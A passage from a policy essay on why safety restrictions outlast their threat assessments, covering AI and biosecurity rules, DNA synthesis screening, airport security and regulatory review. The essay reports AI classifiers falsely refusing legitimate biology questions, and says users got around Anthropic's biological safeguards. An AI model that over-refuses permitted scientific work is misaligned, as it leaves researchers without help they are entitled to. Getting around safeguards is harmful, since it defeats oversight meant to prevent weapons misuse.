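The same department issued both export rules in the same week, but the next administration ended only the model rule. That rule had powerful opponents in the chip and cloud industries and among allied governments. The equipment rule affected a small market and fit the new administration's own aim of slowing China's progress in biotechnology. These differences explain the outcomes better than evidence of danger does, because officials had not measured the danger in either case.

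### The exemption for computational work

The July 2026 ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research exempts most computational work, even developing software that could design new forms of biological agents. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that the policy applies once a scientist plans to make or modify a dangerous agent that a computer helped design.

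A federally funded team can train a model that predicts which mutations would help a flu virus spread, but the ban may apply if the team then wants to build a virus with those mutations. The previous policy was slightly more cautious about modeling. It encouraged institutions to watch for computational models that could directly enable the design of a dangerous pathogen.

There is a good argument for putting the line there. A predicted sequence may not work, and as the Congressional Research Service notes, someone has to make and test it to find out. But nobody can withdraw a model once it is published, and the person who eventually builds the design may not take federal money. Officials also had a reason unrelated to safety for favouring AI. Nextgov points out that the administration had launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up American science with AI.

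The exemption is therefore not an example of a rule being relaxed after evidence showed lower risk. It leaves more responsibility for preventing misuse with whoever controls the making of physical molecules from computer files.

### DNA synthesis screening up to 2025

Laboratories commonly order DNA from companies that synthesize it. Companies that screen their orders compare each one with sequences from dangerous organisms and check that the customer is legitimate. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemicals. Private groups had written screening software for voluntary use by the mid-2000s, before the government issued any guidance.

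The US health department, HHS, issued voluntary guidance on screening synthetic DNA in 2010 and widened it in 2023. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page by ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, compares the two versions. The 2010 version covered only double-stranded DNA and recommended checking for stretches of at least 200 letters that were unique to regulated agents. The 2023 version recommended screening all types of DNA and RNA, in stretches as short as 50 letters, for anything that contributes to disease or toxicity, whether or not the organism is regulated. It also covered benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA.

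Biden's 2023 order turned this advice into a funding condition. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, released on April 29, 2024, would require federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that declared they screened their orders. The condition was due to apply from April 26, 2025.

Under the framework, a supplier could still comply if it identified "exempted sequences", which met the definition of a sequence of concern but posed no known risk of disease or toxicity, according to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The supplier judged each sequence individually. This provided a quick way to release the harmless members of a broad class, which is roughly what Congress left out of the fentanyl law.

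The framework did set a date for stricter screening. Suppliers would at first screen in stretches of 200 letters. From October 13, 2026, they would have to screen in stretches of 50 and look beyond sequences from regulated agents. The lawyer Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, calls this a shift "from resemblance to function", because suppliers would have to catch sequences whose function makes them dangerous. The wider rules would take effect whether or not the evidence of danger had changed, and no date or finding would have narrowed them again.

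There was a sound technical reason to move towards screening by function. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that existing screening software often missed them. After the software's makers improved it, it caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to still work. The team tested the designs only on computers, so it did not show that any of them was toxic. But the finding concerned a specific weakness that the software's makers could act on within months.

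### The long wait for a replacement

The screening framework remained when Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. On May 5, nine days after the funding condition was due to begin, Trump signed the order on gain-of-function research. It also gave the White House science office, OSTP, 90 days, until August 3, to revise or replace the framework.

No revised framework was published. Ossoff (2026), a senator from Georgia, wrote to OSTP in June 2026 that more than 400 days had passed and that it was unclear whether a new framework existed. He asked for an answer by July 17. In September, ASPR was still promising on its page an update "once the revised framework is available". Ram wrote on October 2 that the stricter standard was due in eleven days and that the guidance needed to apply it had not been issued.

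During this period, universities buying DNA were subject to a rule that the government had promised to replace. A stricter version was scheduled, but there were no instructions for following it. Many suppliers kept screening anyway because members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, had their own shared protocol. The delay probably weakened the rule in practice, but no official had decided that less screening was safe. The order that caused the delay had asked for screening that the government could verify and enforce.

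### The National Policy of November 5, 2026

The replacement came fifteen months late, and it is stricter than the framework for nearly everyone it covers. The table draws on NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit that campaigns for stronger biosecurity, and the CITI Program is a company that trains research staff.

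| Question | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the screening? | Mainly the supplier itself | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) verifies the screeners; HHS lists approved suppliers |
| Which orders? | Stretches of 200 letters, falling to 50 in October 2026 | All orders of 50 letters or more |
| What about benchtop machines? | Rules for their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |
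| Who hears about suspicious orders? | Suppliers report them | Verified screeners also report them directly to authorities such as the FBI |
| What happens to violators? | Compliance is a condition of funding | Immediate loss of funding is possible, with up to five years' ineligibility |

One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Suppliers must keep their records for at least eight years.

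The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so the last requirements should apply from about October 11, 2027. It calls for a review at least every four years, but neither NTI nor the Congressional Research Service mentions an expiry date, so the rules stay in force unless someone changes them. Benchtop machines may do limited work offline under conditions that NIST has verified.

NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them. This may be the most important provision for relaxing the rules, because if experiments showed that a listed sequence was harmless, a technical agency could remove it without reopening the policy. It could add newly discovered dangerous sequences just as quickly. The method could serve the same purpose for DNA orders as toxin limits do on the select agent list. But NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of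 funding", and an agency short of money will probably put off removals first, since an unnecessary match only inconveniences a customer.

Biosecurity specialists mostly wanted the policy to go further. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes several of them. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected that a determined person could split an order into short pieces among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, and that people can alter DNA in many ways without ordering any. She would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural outbreaks.

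These criticisms all concern gaps. Esvelt also said the policy would create a lot of work for biosafety officers, but no organised group is asking for less screening. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers, signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The foundation is a think tank that helped to organise the letter.

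Satellite and software companies had lobbied hard to have their restrictions lifted, but DNA manufacturers that already pay for screening benefit from a rule requiring it. Without one, they lose business to rivals that skip it. AI companies may also prefer a checkpoint at the DNA supplier to stricter rules for their own models. These companies may be right to support screening, but if the danger proved smaller than feared, the firms with the most expertise would have little reason to say so. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its own regulator, among the risks of the current political support for screening. She also wants rules that can adapt as the technology changes.

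### Company safeguards adopted as precautions

No federal law sets general limits on what AI models may do in biology, so the safeguards most scientists encounter are the ones AI companies set. Two of these safeguards began explicitly as precautions.

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections on May 22, 2025, when it released the model Claude Opus 4. Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help a person with a basic technical education to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could do this, but had not established that it could, and called the step "precautionary and provisional". The protections included tighter security for the model's weights, as well as separate AI systems, called classifiers, that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones.

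OpenAI took a similar step on July 17, 2025, with ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as having "High" capability in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI then added monitoring and trained the model to refuse more requests.

In both cases, the burden was to prove that the model was safe. Such a safeguard should be easy to remove if later tests are reassuring, because the company that imposed it can act alone. There is no well-documented case of either company doing so for a leading model. This is weak evidence that safeguards stay in place even when risk proves lower, because each new model has been more capable than the last. By 2026, according to the system cards (safety reports) it publishes with its models, Anthropic was treating its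 models as having reached the threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, and it considered the safeguards necessary rather than just precautionary.

The companies' wider frameworks did loosen, but for reasons other than lower risk. When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company wanted to avoid slowing down. Both changes respond to competition, and a careless rival increases the overall danger even if it may also make one company's caution less effective. OpenAI published another framework in May 2026, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks along with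 three other categories.

### False refusals and vetted access

A classifier that blocks questions about weapons will also block some about vaccines, because both may concern the same virus. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's system, in tests before deployment, raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

The average doesn't show which users are most affected. If 2% of conversations concerned biology and all the extra refusals fell on them, the classifier would refuse 19% of biological conversations and hardly affect anyone else. These proportions are invented, but some concentration is likely because the classifier looks for dangerous biology and chemistry. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had cut false alarms to a tenth of the original level, which would reduce the 19% in this example to about 2%. Neither the average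 nor the reported reduction is broken down for working biologists, whose experience matters most here.

That reduction comes closest to an evidence-based loosening of a biological safeguard. Anthropic measured an error and corrected it, which let scientists ask more questions. But it had learned that its filter was imprecise, not that the risk was low, and a better filter can restrict researchers less even while the danger grows.

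The companies also offer exemptions. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a programme to give vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences a less restricted version. Anthropic told customers in biological research that they could ask its sales staff to add them to an approved list. These schemes should suit a pharmaceutical company, which has lawyers and an account manager. A graduate student or a small laboratory abroad may find it much harder to qualify, and neither has any right of appeal.

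According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had got around its biological safeguards, including those that block access from certain regions. Anthropic called them "working scientists" and did not claim that they meant harm. They may have been legitimate researchers whom the rules had wrongly shut out. But a safeguard that a frustrated scientist can evade may not stop a malicious one either, so the episode can support an argument for better access or for stronger controls. OpenAI offers up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a general method for defeating its biological safeguards.

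### Whether the early rules were premature

In 2024 many researchers argued, with good reason, that rules on AI and biology went further than the evidence justified. A RAND study that January found that teams planning a biological attack did not do significantly better with a chatbot and the internet than with the internet alone. OpenAI tested 100 people on similar planning tasks and found that access to GPT-4 raised their accuracy slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin and colleagues concluded that much of the research in the field was speculative or poorly documented and that current models posed no immediate risk. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related argument in September 2024 when he vetoed a bill that would have required developers to guard against mass-casualty weapons, among other harms. He wanted rules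 based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

The critics were right about what researchers had shown by then. Whether this made the rules premature depends on how burdensome they were. The American government's main measures in 2024 were a reporting requirement and a condition on buying DNA. The burden of both was small compared with the losses they were meant to prevent, and the reporting requirement would have produced some of the missing evidence. The critics' objection is much stronger against a rule that blocks research or cannot be undone.

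Later evidence did not settle the matter. A randomised trial put novices in a real laboratory with models from mid-2025 and found no significant uplift on its main measure, which supports the sceptics. One explanation was that laboratory work depends on practical skills that no chatbot can teach, in which case better models would change little. But RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, later analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. If bad advice was part of the obstacle, models that make fewer mistakes could help novices more.

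Anthropic's 2026 judgement about its own models suggests a higher risk than the sceptics describe. A company might exaggerate the power of its products, but Anthropic's safeguards cost it money and annoy customers, which gives it some reason not to. However, the judgement rests largely on tests in which no novice actually makes anything. The sceptics' account of 2024 therefore still holds for that year's models, but it is a poor basis for relaxing rules on the models of late 2026.

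### What ended the government's rules

| Rule | Stated reason | Legal form | Built-in change | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold, October 2023 | AI might help non-experts make weapons | Executive order | Commerce to update the thresholds | Revoked after less than 15 months |
| Export rule on AI models, January 2025 | The same, among other dangers | Interim final regulation | Looser as public models improved | Abandoned after four months |
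| Export rule on laboratory equipment, January 2025 | Data could train models for military use | Interim final regulation | None | Outlived the model rule |
| DNA framework, April 2024 | AI makes synthetic DNA easier to misuse | Funding condition | Tighter from October 2026 | Replaced by a stricter policy |
| Company safeguards, May and July 2025 | Danger could not be ruled out | Company policy | Provisional, in Anthropic's case | Kept for later models |

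Both rules in the first two rows were removed soon after a new president took office, and their legal form or timing made this easy. But the new administration still treated the biological danger as significant. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for mandatory screening by federally funded institutions and for government tests of AI models for biological risks. It had removed rules that it associated with its predecessor and with costs to industry, while building others against the same threat. The reporting threshold would probably have been removed on the first day even if the evidence from 2024 had shown grave danger, because Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the order.

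A future administration could also revise the screening policy. To prevent this, NTI wants Congress to merge S. 3741 (which also provides for a regulatory sandbox) and H.R. 10197 into one law covering every supplier, including those whose customers take no federal money. Under NTI's proposal, the Commerce Department would write the screening rules and review them every two years. A statute would stop a new administration from ending screening on its own, but it could make the rules as hard to loosen as the satellite controls were. Leaving the details to Commerce avoids most of that problem, provided that Commerce uses the reviews to consider which sequences no longer need screening as well as which ones to add.

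## Why restrictions outlast the threat assessments behind them

The time from a rule's start to its first substantial relaxation varies widely across the seven cases, as the table shows.

| Restriction | Legal form | Time to first relaxation | What set the timing | What took its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA Guidelines, 1976 | Funding condition | 2½ years | Evidence on *E. coli* K-12, after procedural delays | Looser Guidelines, then broad exemptions |
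| Select agent rules, 2002 | Regulation under a statute | About 10 years | A presidential order | A shorter list with a stricter top tier |
| Gain-of-function pause, 2014 | Funding condition | 3 years 2 months | A new review process was ready | Review of more pathogens, and later a ban |
| Satellite export controls, 1999 | Statute | 15 years 8 months | An assessment for Congress, then a new law | Lighter controls, except for China |
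| Encryption export limits | Mostly regulation | Some easing from 1983; most limits gone in 2000 | Pressure from business, Congress and the courts | Technical review and reporting |
| Marijuana in Schedule I, 1970 | Statute, but DEA can reschedule | About 55 years | A presidential order | Schedule III, for medical marijuana only |
| AI reporting threshold, 2023 | Executive order | Under 15 months | A change of president | Nothing |

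A restriction's legal form predicts fairly well how quickly it is relaxed. The executive order and the two funding conditions were lifted or relaxed within about three years, while the two restrictions that Congress wrote into statutes lasted longest. But legal form can't be the whole explanation, because the DEA could have moved marijuana to another schedule without Congress.

Recombinant DNA is the only case in which evidence clearly determined when the rules were loosened. In the other cases, evidence often influenced what officials loosened, but a president, a lobby or an administrative step determined when. These seven cases are well-known disputes, not a random sample of rules. The table also leaves out DNA synthesis screening and the class-wide control of fentanyl-related substances, two restrictions that nobody has loosened overall.

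### Crises and what they leave behind

The best-known explanation comes from Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). Higgs argued that the American federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly because of the two world wars and the Great Depression. According to an Econlib summary, the government took on new taxes, programmes and regulatory powers in each crisis and later gave up much of the new power, but never all of it.

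The change lasts partly because people get used to it. The book's publisher, the Independent Institute, lists greater acceptance of bigger government among the legacies of each crisis. *Delineating the Dead Hand of the Past*, a review, points out that Higgs was more interested in coercive power than in spending. His theory therefore also applies to rules that cost the Treasury little. Hall (2025) describes an extension of the theory to "compounded" crises, in which several real or perceived emergencies add to the growth of government. Her example, from a paper with Christopher Coyne, is the American nuclear arsenal.

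The select agent list fits this account. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress extended the controls to possession of the agents. In 2012 the agencies removed many agents from the list but kept the registration system and added Tier 1. During the next crisis, COVID-19, CDC added the chimeric SARS viruses. The recombinant DNA rules do not fit, because NIH exempted most of the field within five years of issuing them. The federal marijuana restriction contradicts the part about acceptance, because it stayed in place after many states stopped accepting it.

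Higgs has critics. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Econlib (2014), objects that Sweden avoided both world wars and had a relatively mild depression, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were also already growing before 1914. In their 2003 article *Accommodating emergencies*, the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that the ratchet theory of emergency powers "lacks a mechanism" that lets powers rise and stops them from falling. They think long-term changes in technology and population more plausibly explain the growth of executive power.

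Sweden shows that a government can grow large without a war, but not that wartime rules end when the war does, which is the question here. A more serious objection is that a theory of ratchets needs a mechanism to explain why the people who impose a rule don't later lift it, since they usually can.

### Blame for whoever lifts the rule

Officials may keep outdated restrictions partly because they fear blame. If an official repeals a security rule and an attack follows, everyone can name who repealed it, but keeping a useless rule causes no single disaster that anyone could trace back to the decision.

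In March 2013 John Pistole, head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens American air passengers, proposed letting them carry small knives, souvenir bats and golf clubs. The agency had tightened its rules after the hijackings of September 11, 2001. Pistole said the knives could not enable terrorists to crash a plane (Associated Press, 2013). After a hostile hearing that month, he told reporters, "Somebody's got to make the decision" (Office of Rep. Swalwell, *TSA chief grilled on knife rule at Congressional hearing*, 2013).

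In May, 145 members of the House asked him to keep the ban. According to Security Magazine, he was still defending his plan on June 2 as the judgement of many security experts worldwide. Three days later he dropped the plan, saying this would let the agency focus on other programmes.

Pistole, who was in charge of the knife ban, had concluded that it no longer guarded against the kind of attack that had led to it, but the ban survived. That is close to a ratchet, except that Pistole was willing to risk the blame and others stopped him. Some of them also had a different danger in mind, since a knife that cannot bring down an aircraft can still injure the crew. A Reuters report carried by NDTV describes a "drumbeat of criticism" from flight attendants and the public. Representative Bennie Thompson complained that TSA had not consulted the people affected before announcing the change, according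 to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Thompson Statement on TSA Announcement Keeping Knives Prohibited Onboard Planes* (2013).

The Clinton administration loosened the encryption controls despite the risk of blame and its own attorney general's public warning. Keeping the limits would also have brought blame, because software companies and many members of Congress were demanding the change. Pistole had no comparable group supporting him, because few passengers care much about carrying a pocketknife.

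### Hidden costs, compliance work and the need for consent

People who lose out because of a restriction often don't know it. Patients don't miss a vaccine that was never developed, and a student who chose another subject because *Brucella* required registration may never wonder what the research would have found. They don't write to agencies, so officials hear too little about the harm a rule does.

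This is true of many research rules, but it does not explain the delay over *Brucella*. Nearly everyone who responded to CDC in 2020 wanted at least one species removed, so officials knew about the objections, but the removal still took almost five more years. Satellite makers also knew roughly what they were losing and had a trade association to speak for them, but they waited more than fifteen years.

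A rule can also give people a financial interest in keeping it. The gain-of-function policy of July 2026 requires institutions to create a new review structure, appoint a responsible official and train researchers every year, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Whoever fills these posts or sells the training will have a reason to want the policy to last. In air travel, TSA sells membership of PreCheck, a faster screening programme that let members keep their shoes on when other passengers had to remove theirs.

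There is little evidence that such interests keep rules in place by themselves. The government abolished the shoe rule in 2025 even though this made PreCheck less attractive. NPR's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem, who announced the change, had to say that she still saw value in the programme. Compliance staff do not always welcome new rules either. The biosafety officers who discussed the 2024 research policy complained that it gave them unfunded work. Businesses that sell compliance are probably a bigger obstacle to relaxing a rule when they are the main source of expert advice on it, as DNA manufacturers may become for synthesis screening.

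Restrictions set by statute are harder to loosen because the House, the Senate and the president normally all have to agree to the change. Passing a new restriction requires the same agreement, but a scandal can produce it quickly. The satellite statute became law about six months after the Loral affair became public. No comparable event occurs when a danger fades, and an early House bill to loosen the satellite controls never became law.

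This explains the satellite case better than any other mechanism. It may also matter for fentanyl-related substances, because Congress did not include a quick way to release harmless chemicals from control, and adding one now would take another act.

### Secret evidence and quiet years

Some threat assessments are secret, which limits who can challenge them. When a classified Defense Department study reportedly concluded that Loral and Hughes had improved Chinese missiles, the companies could dispute the conclusion but could not rebut the study in public. The Defense and State departments had access to the secrets, so they were harder to dismiss than an outside group with the same arguments would have been. Congress changed the law after they reported that the controls on many satellites did little good.

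Secrecy also makes it hard to tell why officials change course. In September 2026, TSA began letting PreCheck members without tickets accompany travellers to the gate at 13 airports, which was ordinary before the 2001 attacks. The agency's application page later listed about 300 airports, then only the original 13 again. The Points Guy could find no explanation for the change (*TSA pauses expansion of Gateside program*). The cause might be a new threat, a staff shortage or a website error, and the public can't judge the decision without knowing which.

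Years without an incident are consistent with both a rule that works and a threat that never existed, so even an official with full access to information and no fear of blame can learn little from them.

Suppose a threat has a 50% chance of being real (the numbers here are invented). If it is real, an attack happens in 10% of years without a rule and in 1% of years with one. If it is not real, no attack happens. Now suppose twenty years pass without an attack.

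Without the rule, a real threat would have stayed quiet that long with a probability of only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The chance that the threat is real therefore falls from 50% to

0.12 / (0.12 + 1) ≈ 11%.

With the rule in force, a real threat would have stayed quiet with a probability of 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, and the same calculation gives

0.82 / (0.82 + 1) ≈ 45%.

An official reviewing a rule after twenty years without an incident can learn almost nothing from that record about whether the rule is needed. The rule may have prevented incidents, or the risk may have been low all along, and the more effective the rule is, the harder it is to tell these apart from its record.

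NIH avoided this problem by feeding altered bacteria to mice, and HHS avoided it for marijuana because millions of people had used the drug despite the ban. Neither method helps much in assessing the risk of deliberate misuse of pathogens. This mechanism probably matters most for biological restrictions, and replacing timid or self-interested officials would not remove it.

### A model with two thresholds

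A simple model separates a ratchet from ordinary excess caution. Suppose that an attack would cost $10 billion, that a rule would certainly prevent it, and that the rule costs society $50 million a year. The rule is worth having if the yearly probability of an attack without it is above

$50 million / $10 billion = 0.5%.

The official who decides would take the blame for the whole $10 billion but bears only a tenth of the rule's cost, $5 million. Passengers, companies or scientists bear the rest. Tightening or loosening the rules also costs the official $2 million in staff time, hearings and political trouble. The official looks one year ahead.

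The official will adopt the rule only if it is expected to prevent more than $7 million in losses, which covers the rule's $5 million cost and the $2 million cost of making the change. This requires the probability of an attack to be above 0.07%. The official will repeal the rule only if the $5 million saved is more than the $2 million cost of the change plus the expected loss from an attack, which requires a probability below 0.03%.

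| Yearly probability of an attack | If there is no rule | If the rule exists | Best for society, ignoring the cost of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5% | Adopts it | Keeps it | Rule |
| 0.07% to 0.5% | Adopts it | Keeps it | No rule |
| 0.03% to 0.07% | Leaves things alone | Keeps it | No rule |
| Below 0.03% | Leaves things alone | Repeals it | No rule |

At a probability of 0.3%, the rule costs society more than it saves, but the official keeps it because they ignore nine-tenths of the cost. The official would adopt the same rule today if it did not exist, so the rule's history makes no difference, and the fault is excess caution rather than a ratchet.

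Suppose the probability starts at 0.01%, jumps to 0.1% after a scare and settles at 0.04%. The official adopts the rule during the scare and keeps it afterwards, although nobody would adopt it at 0.04%. The rule ratchets only in this gap, between 0.03% and 0.07%. In the earlier ten-period example, *q*, the chance that authorities lift a needless rule, would be zero for any danger whose probability settled inside the gap.

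The two faults need different remedies. If the official felt the full $50 million, the thresholds would rise to 0.52% and 0.48%, which would remove nearly all the excess caution but leave the gap unchanged. Making changes cheaper would narrow the gap but leave the official far too cautious. With these numbers, most of the needless strictness comes from excess caution, so cheaper repeal procedures alone would achieve little.

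Blame can widen the gap considerably. If lifting the rule cost the official the equivalent of $6 million in political trouble, more than the $5 million the official feels from keeping it, the official would not repeal it even at a probability of zero. A longer time horizon narrows the gap. Although most political appointees leave sooner, an official who expected to stay for ten years and could spread the $2 million over that time would adopt the rule above 0.052% and repeal it below 0.048%.

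The model leaves out a good deal, including that real rules stop only some attacks and that nobody knows the probability of a biological attack to a hundredth of a percentage point. An official who could not tell whether that probability was 0.03% or 0.3% would probably leave the rule in place.

### Shoes and liquids at the airport

Airport security offers an example outside biology. In December 2001 Richard Reid tried to attack an airliner with a bomb in his shoe. American airports began screening shoes soon afterwards, and removing them became formal policy in 2006, according to Travel Weekly's *It's official*. The government ended the requirement on July 8, 2025, with immediate effect. Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025) notes that general passengers could keep their shoes on for the first time in 19 years.

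Noem cited better screening technology, other layers of security and stricter identity checks. She did not claim that terrorists had become less interested in hiding bombs in shoes. Due (2025), in *DHS*, reports that she also wanted airports to move faster before the United States hosted the World Cup and the Olympics. In the model, the technology lowered the chance that an attack would succeed without the rule, and the coming events made officials feel more of the cost of queues. Doubling the share of the cost that the official feels, from a tenth to a fifth, raises the repeal threshold from 0.03% to 0.08%.

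PreCheck members had kept their shoes on for years, but TSA had vetted them, so their safe record is weak evidence about the risk from other passengers.

The limit on liquids has lasted longer. In August 2006 the British government announced that it had uncovered a plot to blow up transatlantic flights with explosives hidden in soft-drink containers. Security rules tightened overnight, and by late 2006 both Britain and the United States limited liquids in cabin bags to containers of 100 millilitres, about 3.4 ounces. Calder (2026), in *100ml liquid limits and electronics*, recalls that the limit began as "a temporary measure". Britain then took a long time to loosen it:

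| Date | What happened in Britain |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Boris Johnson promises easier rules at major airports by 2022 |
| December 2022 | The government plans to end the limit in 2024, using new scanners |
| June 2024 | A week after the deadline, it orders airports with new scanners to restore the limit |
| January 2026 | Heathrow completes a £1 billion upgrade and allows containers of up to two litres |

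Stansted, Luton and Manchester still had the 100-millilitre limit on liquids when Heathrow finished installing its new scanners, according to Afar's *Getting Through Security at London's Heathrow Airport Just Got Much Easier*. Amsterdam's main airport kept the limit even though its scanners were good enough for passengers to leave liquids in their bags.

The American limit on carry-on liquids remains. A former head of TSA said in late 2024 that its end was "not around the corner", according to The Points Guy's *London's Heathrow Airport ends carry-on liquids restrictions*. In September 2026 the agency was considering letting some members of its PreCheck programme, who would again be the first to benefit, bring bottles of water through new lanes with 3D luggage scanners, according to ABC13 Houston's *TSA considering allowing some travelers to bring water bottles through security* (2026). CBS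 News' *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles* (2026) reports that TSA was not ready to drop the limit for everything else.

The limit on liquids in airport hand luggage has lasted longer than officials promised, but it has less clearly outlasted the danger. The 2006 plot that prompted it was real, and courts convicted the plotters. The main change since then is that new scanners can detect liquid explosives, so airports without them still have the original reason for the limit. Amsterdam's airport, which has the scanners but keeps the limit, is a better example of a restriction outlasting its justification, unless officials there doubt what the scanners can do.

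A government can relax a biological rule because the threat has shrunk or because something else now guards against it. In the second case, relaxing the rule is only as safe as the replacement. Britain's reversal in 2024 shows that officials may need to withdraw a relaxation soon after granting it, even one they planned for years.

### Government programmes do end

In *After Enactment* (2010), the political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed American domestic spending programmes created since 1971. They found that programmes do end, and that a programme is more vulnerable when the party balance in Congress shifts away from what it was when the programme was created.

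The AI reporting threshold and the 2024 policy on dangerous pathogens ended in a similar way, under a new president from the other party. This is evidence against the claim that restrictions last forever, but it does not show that they end when risk falls, because a change in party control is not evidence that the danger has fallen.

A restriction could outlast a spending programme because it can stay in force with hardly any budget, while a programme needs money, which gives legislators regular occasions to cut it. But a programme could also last longer than a restriction, because its beneficiaries know exactly what they would lose, while the people a precautionary rule protects usually never notice it. Research on spending programmes therefore can't establish how long restrictions typically last. Researchers could test this better by following a large set of safety rules from adoption and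 recording separate estimates of the danger each year.

### When a rule should outlast the scare

It is sensible for some restrictions to persist, because a crisis can teach people something that remains true after they calm down. Posner and Vermeule (2004) suggest that public support for more security at a moderate cost to civil liberties may reflect "a simple recalculation of costs". Someone who learned from COVID-19 how much damage a pandemic does has a reason to want permanently stricter laboratory rules, whatever the origin of that virus. Vermeule (2008) argues that executives usually gain authority in an emergency, but that the right question is whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. By the same reasoning, a select agent list that still has more entries than it did in 2000 is not necessarily a failure.

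Changing a rule also has real costs. If the $2 million in the model covers retraining staff and rewriting procedures, society bears the cost as well as the official, and a small gap between the thresholds is efficient. Laboratories would not benefit from a list that changed every time an estimate moved slightly.

The strongest reason to wait before lifting a rule is that the danger may return before officials can restore the rule. If the yearly probability in the model falls to 0.3%, lifting the rule saves society $20 million a year, because the rule costs $50 million and prevents an expected loss of $30 million. But if the probability then jumps to 2% and officials need two years to restore the rule, the expected net loss over those two years is $300 million, which cancels fifteen years of savings.

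Lifting a rule early is less risky if officials can restore it quickly. If the CDC could count on relisting any agent as fast as it listed the chimeric SARS viruses, it would have less reason to keep agents on the list when their danger is in doubt. The exception is an agent whose danger would become apparent only after someone had released it.

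## Retrospective review and how rarely it repeals rules

Every American administration since Jimmy Carter's has ordered agencies to re-examine existing rules so that they don't outlast their purpose, according to *Learning from Experience* (Aldy 2014), a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States. These retrospective reviews, or lookbacks, have changed many rules, mostly in small ways, but official figures rarely show how many they repealed. The Code of Federal Regulations grew from 54,834 pages in 1970 to 190,260 in 2023, according to the White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026). Page counts are a poor measure of strictness, since exemptions also add pages, but lookbacks did not remove text as fast as agencies added it.

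### How a lookback works

An agency has far more rules than its staff can study, so it first has to choose which ones to review. Some agencies ask the public for suggestions or wait for petitions. The Mine Safety and Health Administration reviews rules when companies keep asking for waivers, which is an easy way to find outdated rules.

The agency then gathers data on what happened under the rule and estimates what would have happened without it. A fall in accidents does not prove that the rule worked, since accidents may have been falling already. The agency needs a comparison, such as similar firms that the rule did not cover.

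The agency then compares the results with its original forecast. Aldy cites a 2002 study of air bag rules, which found that regulators had overestimated how well air bags work and how many people would die without them, and had underestimated how many people wear seat belts. Officials can use findings this specific to see which assumptions to correct.

A retrospective review does not itself change a rule. To repeal the rule, the agency generally has to start a new rulemaking, following the same procedure it used to adopt it. The staff who do this work are also needed to write new rules. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered a 90-day moratorium on new rules, which freed staff to review old ones, but some agencies said 90 days was too short for a thorough review.

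### What the reviews changed

The oldest general review requirement still in force is section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980. Agencies must review a rule within ten years if it has a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small businesses or other small entities. They must consider whether the rule is still needed, what complaints it has drawn, how complex it is, whether it overlaps with other rules, and how much conditions have changed. Aldy reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the workplace safety agency, OSHA, applied this requirement only to rules that they had predicted would have such an impact. A rule that proved unexpectedly costly could therefore go unreviewed, although retrospective review should catch that kind of rule.

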